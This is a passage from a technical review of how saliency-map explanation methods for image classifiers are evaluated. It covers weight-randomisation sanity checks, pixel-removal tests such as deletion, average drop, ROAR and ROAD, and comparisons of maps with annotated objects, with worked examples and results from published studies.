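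One reason lies in SSIM. For each window of two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in the window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is about zero. For speckle with a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor is then 0.0009/0.0809 = 0.01. For smooth maps that vary by only 0.01 within a window, it is 0.0009/0.0011 = 0.82. Both pairs are equally unrelated, but the speckle passes the test and the smooth maps seem to fail it. This probably explains Grad-CAM's high SSIM, since its maps are upsampled from a coarse grid.

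A program that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score on this test. Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods, because a low similarity can come from noise already in the map as well as from randomising the weights.

### Why a good map may hardly change

The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's calculation unchanged. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16, randomised the rest and made maps with relevance propagation. Faces, the outline of a fish and a golf ball stood out both before and after randomisation, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed dark. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the grass, no layer above them can use it, so a correct map has to stay dark there.

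Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the weights are random. Suppose a unit with random weights takes input from two equally large groups of cells, one five times as active as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 6% of the time. The random weights change the unit's value, but the same places in the image usually contribute the most to it.

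Each block in a ResNet also has a path around its convolutions. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The relevance map also hardly changed, because most of the relevance had passed along the path around the convolution. A map should hardly change when the network's output hardly changes, so a method could only do better in this test by describing the network less accurately.

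Binder and colleagues accept that a map should react to the weights, but they recommend using the test only to detect whether there is any effect, not to compare methods that show one. Detecting an effect still requires a threshold for how much the map must change. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings SSIM below 0.99, so a method can pass even when its map looks almost the same afterwards.

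### Repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two repairs. The first, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that the trained features disappear first. As expected, the averaging worsened the results of the gradient and SmoothGrad and barely affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. In these experiments, the noise that averaging can remove accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between methods.

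The second repair, Efficient MPRT, drops the comparison of the two maps. It sorts the values of a map into bins, calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of values in bin i, and reports the relative rise in ξ after randomising every layer. With four bins and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the shares become equal, it is 1.39, a rise of 47%. Only two maps are necessary, and the order of the layers no longer matters. Pure noise has the same entropy before and after, so it scores about zero.

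This version ranks guided backpropagation above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. That may be because gradient maps start out so noisy that their entropy has less room to rise. The measure can also fail to detect a change in the map, because entropy depends on how many pixels have each value and not on where they are. If randomisation moved the bright region from the bird to the sky, the score could still be zero.

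Hedström and colleagues tried four combinations of network and dataset, and no method came first on all of them. In some, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of relevance propagation ranked slightly below random noise. All the methods reacted to the weights to some degree, so all passed when the test is read as yes or no, as Binder and colleagues recommend. Hedström and colleagues also graded the tests by whether their results stay steady under slight disturbances of the image or the weights and change under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test averaged 0.61 over 16 settings, and the other two scored slightly higher, with 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one.

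A newer proposal compares the calculations behind the maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes relevance propagation as a random walk from the class score back to the pixels. If Π_A(ζ) and Π_B(ζ) are the probabilities of taking route ζ through two networks, the distance between them is

H = √(1 − Σ_ζ √(Π_A(ζ) · Π_B(ζ)))

This distance is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the networks have no route in common. It jumped when the first layer was randomised and levelled off near the value for fully random networks. The maps changed less. With every weight random, one form of relevance propagation on a vision transformer produced maps that had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with its original maps, the highest of all the methods tested. Another form had a correlation of 0.341 on VGG-16.

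A large distance does not make up for such a map's failure, because H can rise without any change in the network's scores. For example, swapping two filters in a layer, together with the weights applied to their outputs, leaves every score and every map unchanged, but H rises because the routes now run through different filters. *Playing the Network Backward* itself concludes that the maps still fail.

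### How CAM methods fare

The SVD-Fusion CAM paper contains a weight test of CAM methods on 60 of its brain scans. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised first the classifier alone, then all layers down to a middle block and finally down to a shallow one. The table gives the absolute rank correlation with the original map, averaged over five random draws:

| Method | Classifier only | Down to the middle block | Down to the shallow block |
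|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Eigen-CAM's correlation of 1.00 follows from its definition, since it calculates its weights from the feature maps without using the classifier. The order in which the layers are randomised can decide whether a method passes the test. Randomising from the bottom up would change the feature maps, and therefore Eigen-CAM's map, at the first step.

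LayerCAM uses only positive gradients, so random gradients brighten every active cell instead of largely cancelling out. With a random classifier, its map therefore mostly shows how active each cell is. The high correlation suggests that the same is largely true with the trained classifier. Grad-CAM++, which also drops negative gradients, comes next in the table.

Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps depend on the features the network learned, but hardly on how the classifier uses them. Both correlations fall to about 0.55 once the trained features disappear, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the maps are determined largely by image structure and not by what the network learned. Still, because the maps hardly depend on how the classifier uses the features, they can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

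The differences among the lowest values mean little, because even unrelated maps rarely have a correlation of exactly zero. With ten independent values per map, the absolute rank correlation between unrelated maps averages about 0.27, and a smooth map on an 8 by 8 grid may not hold many more than ten independent values. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also decline to rank the methods that clearly react to the classifier.

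Jalwana and colleagues show an example in which the CAMERAS map changes as soon as the output layer of a ResNet is randomized. They expect this to hold in general because the method builds its map entirely from the network's signals. LayerCAM is a counterexample to this reasoning, since it also uses only the network's activations and gradients.

### Tasks with a known answer

A trained and an untrained network can produce similar maps that are both correct. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so both networks may respond to it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the 2018 results partly reflect the choice of such tasks. They constructed tasks in which the correct map is known and should differ from an untrained network's.

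In one task, each picture showed a digit, sometimes with a rectangle or circle added. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. On the same picture, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the first of two groups of classes. The maps of a trained ResNet-18 were positive only on the espresso, while those of an untrained copy covered both photographs.

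So guided backpropagation passes here, although it failed in 2018. Yona and Greenfeld judge the maps by eye on a few examples, and the second network was right only about 77% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than a measured share of the mass. But it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never reacts to training, and it suggests that the weight test is too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods.

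In all these tasks, the person judging the map knew where to look, unlike someone searching for an unknown shortcut. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that every training picture of a car has a white square in the same corner, and that the gradient map of a marked image usually peaks inside the square. A user who had never heard of the squares could easily dismiss a bright corner in a single speckled map as noise. They could find the squares by recording where the maps peak over many images, because real objects rarely sit in the same corner every time. Comparing the maps with those of a second network trained without squares would give clearer evidence, but nobody would train that network without already suspecting the squares.

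Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. If every training photograph of a car were slightly blurred, the network could learn to recognise cars by their soft edges. Its map might then be bright along the car's outline, as it would be for a network that had learned the car's shape.

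## Testing a map by removing and restoring pixels

A map can depend on every weight in the network and still highlight pixels that made no difference to the answer. A more direct check is to change the highlighted pixels and run the network again. Hiding them should lower the class probability, and keeping only them should preserve it. The test needs no annotations, but its result depends heavily on what replaces the hidden pixels.

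### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018), the paper behind the random-mask method of the same name, introduced the two best-known measures. For deletion, one removes pixels in order, from the brightest in the map to the darkest, and records the probability of the class along the way. If P_j is the probability after step j of n, the score is the area under the curve:

area = (1/n) · (P_0/2 + P_1 + … + P_{n−1} + P_n/2)

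A small area is better because it means the probability fell quickly. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

Suppose that a photograph of a gazelle has four patches. The head adds 0.5 to the probability of "gazelle", the body 0.3, the grass 0.1 and the sky nothing. Three maps that rank the patches differently give these deletion curves:

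| Order of removal | Probability after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.24 |
| Grass, sky, head, body | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 0.59 |
| Sky, grass, body, head | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.66 |

Random orders have an average area of 0.45, so the second map is worse than chance. Inserting the patches in the order of the first row gives 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, an area of 0.66. This produces the images of the last row in reverse, so with the same filling, insertion is equivalent to deleting the least important pixels first.

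The two measures disagree when the evidence is redundant. Suppose that two of the patches each show a gazelle, and that the probability is 0.9 if at least one gazelle is visible and 0.1 if neither is. One map ranks both gazelles first, while another ranks one gazelle first and the other last. Both maps have an insertion area of 0.8, which does not reflect that the second map misses a gazelle. The deletion area is 0.4 for the first map and 0.8 for the second.

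*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion gives better scores to sharp maps and insertion gives better scores to spread-out ones. The paper treats deletion as the better test because insertion starts from a black image, which is far from any real input.

Neither score means much without a random order for comparison. In a test on plant diseases in *AgroVisNet* (2026), Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ reached insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925, but a random order reached 0.902. *endoExplain* (2026) tested five CAM methods on a classifier of colonoscopy images. On the 172 images with high scores, deleting the highlighted pixels lowered the raw class score by between 0.52 and 1.69 on average, depending on the method, while random deletion lowered it by 1.91. Over all 1,000 images, HiResCAM was the only CAM method whose deletions lowered the score on average, by 0.32, while random deletion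 lowered it by 0.56. Random deletion may have had a larger effect because many small holes can disturb a network more than one compact hole, even if they hide less of the object.

### Average drop and average increase

Instead of drawing a curve, one can multiply the image by the map, so that dark areas of the map turn black, and run the network once. If the probability is P for the full image and Q for the masked one, then

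drop = 100 · max(0, P − Q) / P

Average drop is the mean of this value over many images, and lower is better. Average increase is the percentage of images for which Q is higher than P. Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with Q in the denominator. This is probably a mistake, because a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 would then count as a drop of 300%.

A map of ones everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so its average drop is zero, the best possible score. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) set one corner pixel of this map to zero and called it Fake-CAM. Without that change, Q would always equal P and the average increase would also be zero. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM's average drop was 0.15% with VGG-16 and 0.38% with ResNet-50, compared with 26.1% and 8.6% for Score-CAM, the best real method.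 Fake-CAM's average increase was 45.5% and 47.5%, probably because blackening one corner pixel raises the probability about as often as it lowers it. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both measures for all six of their networks, but Score-CAM had a higher average increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

The same weakness affects comparisons between real methods. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 12.8% and Grad-CAM 33.0%, but the values of the Grad-CAM++ maps were twice as high on average, so part of its advantage comes from hiding less of the picture. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) likewise found that applying a higher threshold to the map raises average drop and lowers average increase.

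Figures from different papers are hardly comparable. This 33.0% for Grad-CAM is about midway between Cai's result and that of Sahar and colleagues for the same method and network.

### A composite score and how to fool it

To penalise maps like Fake-CAM, Poppi and colleagues combined average drop with two other measures. Complexity is the mean value of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, made by the same method from the masked image, and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The composite, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, with all values as fractions:

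ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop) )

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any of its parts is low. One part is 1 minus the complexity. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero.

Domeniconi and colleagues found a trivial map that still scores well on ADCC. It has the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, which keep the usual rescaling from changing it. The masked image is then the same picture at half strength, which a network often still recognises. If the drop is 20%, the parts of ADCC are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the score is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.25) = 0.71, compared with 0.54 for Grad-CAM on VGG-16. A constant of 0.25 would score even higher if the network still recognised the picture. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, the half-strength map scored about as well as real CAM methods on both average drop and ADCC.

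### Retraining after removal

A network may fail on a masked picture because the mask looks unfamiliar, rather than because the mask hides something the network needs. The harbour seal study in the first section had this problem.

RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), addresses this by training a new network on images with holes:

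1. Make a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the brightest t% of the pixels in each image with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times for each method and each value of t.

The lower the accuracy after retraining, the better the map. Retraining takes a lot of computing time. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured 65 minutes for one method on CIFAR-10, compared with 18 seconds without retraining. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10 because retraining takes so long. In that test, the accuracy fell only after 70% of the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients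 or guided backpropagation were removed.

That result does not prove that the maps were wrong. The ROAR paper notes that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. The retrained network is also different from the one the map explains. In the earlier example where every training picture of a car had a white square in the corner, a correct map highlights the square. Once the square is removed, a new network can learn to recognise cars by their shape, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the correct map a bad score.

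The holes can also reveal the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* mentions that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, and Rong and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it classified almost 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They write the information about the class C that remains in an altered image x′ as

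I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where M is the mask and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term is what the test should measure, the class information in the remaining pixel values. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third compensates for the second only if the altered image does not give the mask away. If every removed pixel has the same grey value, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero.

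### Filling the holes from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues therefore make the removed pixels hard to spot. In their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise:

x = (1/6) · (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

For example, if the direct neighbours have values 60, 60, 90 and 90 and the diagonal ones have values 60, 60, 120 and 120, the new value is 300/6 + 360/12 = 80. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so a program solves them together.

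This made the test much more consistent. The test ranked eight saliency methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant. With a fixed filling value and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61. Retraining also made little difference now, as the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining and took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

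For a single image, Domeniconi and colleagues turn the two orders into one number. They remove k = 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels and average the differences

ROAD = mean over k of [ P(least relevant k removed) − P(most relevant k removed) ]

A constant map gets a score near zero, because its order is arbitrary.

ROAD makes the altered images more natural, but a large removed area still turns into a smooth patch. Like ROAR, it can also give a map a better result after the map is blurred, although blurring cannot add information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps with a Gaussian filter. This improved the mean ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the mean ROAD result in 78. Taking the maximum over small windows of the map had a similar effect. These results fit the 2021 study, in which smoothing one method's maps was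 enough to bring its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

The reason is the shape of the holes. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from bird photographs and retrained, accuracy was still 71%, but it was only 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. A retrained network can reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole bird's head. CAM maps are smooth because of their coarse grids, so they have an advantage over pixel-gradient maps in these tests whether or not they describe the network better. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the maps are. A stricter control would move the same holes to a random place in the image, changing only their position.

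### Checking the measures against a known answer

Domeniconi and colleagues compared these measures on images where they assume the correct map is known. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a busy scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's colour, size, angle and position are random. All six classes use the same backgrounds, so the class cannot be predicted from the background alone. The test images use scenes that do not appear in training.

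They ran ten saliency methods on VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer Swin-Tiny. Five were CAM methods, applied to a shallow layer. The other five included Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered images. The quality of a map L was its cosine similarity to the mask G of the shape:

similarity = Σ_p L(p) G(p) / (‖L‖ · ‖G‖)

They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with this similarity. Average drop had the lowest correlation. The highest belonged to their own measure, ARCC, which replaces average drop in the composite with ROAD:

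ARCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD )

They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. The FunnyBirds score averages three measures: whether the map covers the necessary parts of the bird, whether the importance it gives each part matches the change in the network's output when that part is missing, and whether it highlights the right parts when the target class changes. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and average drop again came last.

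The shapes experiment assumes that the networks use exactly the pixels of the shape. Domeniconi and colleagues support this with the networks' test accuracy of about 99%. That accuracy shows that the networks do not depend on memorised backgrounds, but not which pixels of the shape they use. Three corners are enough to recognise a triangle, for example. If a network used only a quarter of the shape's pixels, a map that highlighted exactly that quarter would have a similarity of √(1/4) = 0.5. A poor map that covered the whole shape and three times as much background would also get 0.5.

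Some background pixels are evidence, too. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to respond to the background pixels inside the outline. Comparing maps with a mask of the shape's own pixels penalizes a map that highlights those pixels. The experiment is good evidence against average drop, which fails for reasons that the trivial maps also demonstrate, but weaker evidence for ranking ARCC above ROAD. ARCC rewards compact maps directly, and because many of the shapes are small, compact maps also tend to be more similar to the masks.

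ARCC can also be manipulated. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so squaring every value in the map leaves ROAD unchanged but lowers complexity. Suppose that coherency is 0.9, ROAD is 0.7 and squaring reduces complexity from 0.4 to 0.2 without affecting coherency. ARCC then rises from 0.71 to 0.79, although the map contains no new information about the network. Domeniconi and colleagues show the opposite effect with a Grad-CAM++ map. Taking its eighth root left ROAD at 0.71 but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. They consider this sensitivity an advantage because it separates broad maps from compact ones.

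### Maps optimised for the test

One can search directly for a map that scores well. Opti-CAM, described earlier, searches for the feature-map weights that maximise the class score of the masked image, which is nearly the same as minimising the drop. Even so, its maps extended into the unseen rows in the test with the masked VGG-16.

SEAMS, by Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, does without feature maps and adjusts a mask of the full image. Pixels outside the mask become a mixture of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. If x̃ is the resulting picture, the search minimises

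(P(x̃) − P(x))² + λ·α

averaged over small random changes to x̃. Here α is a budget that limits the size of the mask, and λ is 2. The result is a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the probability. Trędowicz and colleagues tested it mainly on vision transformers. When they kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest as in ROAD, the class had a probability of 74% on one of them, compared with 56% for the best rival. This is better evidence than an ordinary insertion score would be, because the filling differs from the one used in the search. On ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network for retinal photographs, the lead over SmoothGrad in a removal test was not statistically significant.

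Optimising for longer did not always help. On 100 images, the probability with 10% of the pixels kept was 80% after 50 steps and 73% after 500. Running 500 steps took 49 seconds per image. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so the mask ranks fewer of the pixels that the test keeps.

The masks also show that the pixels sufficient for a classification can differ from the pixels the network used. In a picture of several strawberries, SEAMS usually highlights only one or a few, because these are enough for the classification. As with the two gazelles above, such a map can score very well on insertion and badly on deletion.

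*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which divides the image into 64 regions and searches for the k regions that give the highest score when only they are visible. It draws random sets, keeps the best ones, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round and repeats. If a full ranking is needed, a greedy search orders the remaining regions by repeatedly adding the one that raises the score most. On images that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, starting from TRACE instead of using greedy search alone raised the insertion area, the measure TRACE optimises, from 0.841 to 0.848, but worsened the deletion area from 0.130 to 0.142.

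An optimised score still shows that the chosen pixels are enough to produce the measured probability with the filling used. It does not show that the network relied on them in the full image. For a different purpose, Gu and colleagues applied TRACE to questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, had answered wrongly. In 255 of 270 cases, they found a set of regions that made the model answer correctly. Those regions cannot explain the wrong answer it gave from the whole image. A measure that the search did not optimise, or a different filling, is therefore more informative than the optimised score.

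### Which CAM methods lead

No CAM method leads on all the measures. Sahar and colleagues compared six older methods with their own, ADAPT-CAM, on 500 images per dataset. ADAPT-CAM came first on all four measures for both ImageNet networks and for a set of flower photographs, though its lead on insertion and deletion was mostly small. The best of the older methods were:

| Network and images | Insertion | Deletion | Average drop | Average increase |
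|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM++ |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Score-CAM | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
| ResNet-50, flowers | Score-CAM | Score-CAM | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |

Eigen-CAM had the lowest deletion area on both ImageNet networks, although its map is the same for every class. A low deletion area therefore does not show that a map explains why the network chose one class over another. Eigen-CAM's lead was also within the margin of error. Its area was 0.092 against 0.094 for Grad-CAM++ on DenseNet-121, and 0.088 against 0.093 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

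The methods rank differently in other recent comparisons. In *AgroVisNet*, Grad-CAM had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM++, 41.5% against 61.6%, the reverse of the ImageNet results. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), Score-CAM had the best overlap with the annotated birds, but its deletion area of 0.426 was 2.6 times that of the paper's own method. Either ShapleyCAM or LayerCAM, depending on the convolutional network, ranked first among the CAM methods in the ARCC scores given earlier for unrefined maps from a shallow layer.

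How a map is processed can matter as much as which method is used. Eshghi and colleagues' ScoreCAM++ keeps Score-CAM's approach but passes the feature maps through a function that separates high and low values more strongly. On VGG-19, this change alone greatly reduced the average drop. Since a constant map can also have a very low average drop, the improvement would be more convincing with a ROAD score and a random control of the same shape.

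## Comparing maps with annotated objects and with people's judgments

Removal tests compare a map with the network's behaviour on altered images. An older check compares the map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. The score is easy to understand and needs no further passes through the network. It measures localisation, but people often read it as evidence of faithfulness.

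### Four measures that can disagree

Three of the measures are familiar from earlier tests: the pointing game, the share of mass, and lift, which is that share divided by the fraction of the image that the object covers. Medical papers usually call the pointing game's percentage of hits the hit rate. The fourth measure, overlap or intersection over union (IoU), requires a threshold. If M is the region where the map exceeds the threshold and G is the object, then

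overlap = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

where the bars stand for area. It is 1 if the two regions match exactly and 0 if they do not touch.

Suppose that an image has 100 cells. A narrow map highlights 4 of them almost evenly, and a broad map highlights 25, including the same 4. Both have their peak among those 4 cells. The small object covers exactly the narrow map's cells, and the large one exactly the broad map's:

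| Object | Map | Pointing game | Share of mass | Lift | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cells | Narrow | Hit | 100% | 25 | 100% |
| 4 cells | Broad | Hit | 16% | 4 | 16% |
| 25 cells | Narrow | Hit | 100% | 4 | 16% |
| 25 cells | Broad | Hit | 100% | 4 | 100% |

The ranking of the maps by overlap reverses as object size changes, and the pointing game cannot distinguish the maps. Lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the object's share of the image, so it can reach 71 for an object that covers 1.4% of the image but only 2.3 for one that covers 44%. An average lift over objects of different sizes therefore depends mostly on the small ones.

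The threshold can also reverse a ranking. Rattenberry (2022), in the thesis *Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning*, measured how well maps of a ResNet-34 overlapped with a small watermark on chest X-rays. The thresholds are percentages of the highest possible value:

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.079 | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.136 |
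| Eigen-CAM | 0.125 | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.075 |
| FullGrad | 0.075 | 0.286 | 0.530 | 0.384 |

FullGrad came last of five methods at a threshold of 50% and first at 90%. Its maps contain a faint pattern across the whole image, which only the higher threshold removes.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compares CAM with Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 and finds that their ranking depends on the threshold applied to the maps. Qiu drew a box around the thresholded region and counted a success if its overlap with a radiologist's box was at least 0.1. With the threshold halfway between a map's lowest and highest values, CAM succeeded on 52.7% of 984 boxes and Grad-CAM on 56.9%. With the best threshold for each method, CAM succeeded on 58.8% and Grad-CAM on 58.1%.

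In a standard DenseNet, the CAM and Grad-CAM maps are proportional before the ReLU, so the gap between their results at the halfway threshold probably comes from later processing. If a map runs from −4 to 10, the halfway point is 3. If a ReLU first sets the negative values to zero, the halfway point is 5, and the region above it is smaller. CAM's boxes had a median area 5.9 times that of the radiologist's box, compared with 2.8 times for Grad-CAM. A box with 5.9 times the area cannot have an overlap above 1/5.9 = 0.17. When Qiu chose thresholds that gave boxes of similar size, CAM and Grad-CAM had success rates of 58.6% and 57.8%.

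### Why overlap does not measure faithfulness

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct. A network may recognise trains by the tracks and boats by the water, and an accurate map would get a low score. People cannot draw the right outline by hand either, because anyone who knew which pixels the network used would not need a map. The same objection applies to asking people how well a map fits the object, since they are estimating the overlap by eye.

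A map can also score well without explaining the classifier. Qiu built one by comparing each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and highlighting the unusual patches. It used a separate network trained without diagnoses, and nothing from the classifier. Averaged over eight findings, its boxes located the finding 50.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for CAM and 53.3% for Grad-CAM. Multiplying this map by the classifier's CAM map raised the success rate to 59.8%. But the combined map was less faithful to the classifier than CAM or Grad-CAM, as measured by agreement with the effects of covering parts of the image.

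The usual reply is that overlap is informative when the evidence is known to lie on the object. Rattenberry ensured this by randomly relabeling chest X-rays and adding a watermark at a random place in every positive image, so that only the watermark could predict the label. The ResNet-34 classified more than 97.5% of the validation images correctly, so it must have used the watermark.

Even here the correct map is not known exactly, because the network may recognise the watermark from only part of it. Rattenberry also used only ten images per experiment. FullGrad had the highest average overlap across all thresholds, at 0.276, and Eigen-CAM came second at 0.224, even though its map does not depend on the class. Draelos and Carin write that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful. A test with a planted cue can still show that a method fails, which is useful for the many methods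 and layers that have no such proof.

When a method is provably exact for a network, Draelos and Carin use the overlap of its maps with the object to assess the network rather than the method. They found average overlaps of about 29% for HiResCAM on two such networks, and concluded that these networks made some use of the background. That does not follow from the overlap alone. If a network recognises dogs only by the head, and the head makes up a fifth of the dog, an exact map has an overlap of 20% even though the network makes no use of the background. The share of the map's mass outside the object would be better evidence of background use.

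### An exact map that overlaps less

The same experiment shows how overlap can favour the wrong method. Draelos and Carin used 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC with 2,148 outlines, and two networks for which HiResCAM is exact. To make the comparison fair, they chose the best threshold separately for each method, class and network.

| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |
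| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |

Using overlap to measure faithfulness would favor Grad-CAM, the less faithful method here. The differences are small, and on the DenseNet variant HiResCAM had the higher overlap for nine of the 20 classes. On the ResNet variant, the largest gap was for sofas, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 36.3% and HiResCAM's was 28.3%. Grad-CAM was also clearly ahead for people, at 29.4% against 23.5%.

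Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM overlaps more with annotated objects because it highlights places the network did not use. A classifier often relies on a small, distinctive part of an object, and Grad-CAM also brightens other parts where the same feature maps are active. This makes the map a worse explanation but may make it a better starting point for outlining objects.

They also showed crowd workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps of the same image side by side, without naming the methods, for 250 pairs of an image and a class. Workers were asked which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five workers answered each of the three questions for each pair, giving 3,750 judgments from 42 people. Workers chose Grad-CAM's map more often than HiResCAM's as the bigger one for 16 of the 20 classes, as the smoother or rounder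 one for all 20, and as the more focused one for 18. For sofas, 80% of the answers on focus favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. For potted plants, HiResCAM led on focus by 45% to 40%.

People who judge maps by how well they cover the object may therefore prefer the less faithful map. The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the workers which map they would trust or which explained the network better. Some classes also had few images, so their percentages are uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a method by looking at examples, which many papers on sharper maps use to support their claims.

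### Larger networks do not reliably give better-placed maps

Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks, which might learn more meaningful features, produce maps that fit the object better, in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They trained or fine-tuned 11 networks (ResNets, DenseNets and two vision transformers) with 7 to 303 million parameters. The three tasks were to detect lung infections on X-rays, to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), also on X-rays, and to classify photographs of pets. They made maps with five methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, for 200 test images in each of three training runs.

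The first measure is rank accuracy. If the annotated region contains n pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's n brightest pixels that lie inside the region. The second measure is the average of the share of the map's positive mass inside the region and the share of its negative mass outside it.

Three families of networks, three datasets, five methods and two measures give 90 comparisons of network size. The differences were not statistically significant in 48 of them. In the other 42, the largest network came first 11 times, and a smaller one did as well or better 31 times. Each family had between two and four sizes, so the largest would come first about a third of the time if size had no effect. 11 out of 42 is, if anything, slightly less than that. Most of the differences were also small.

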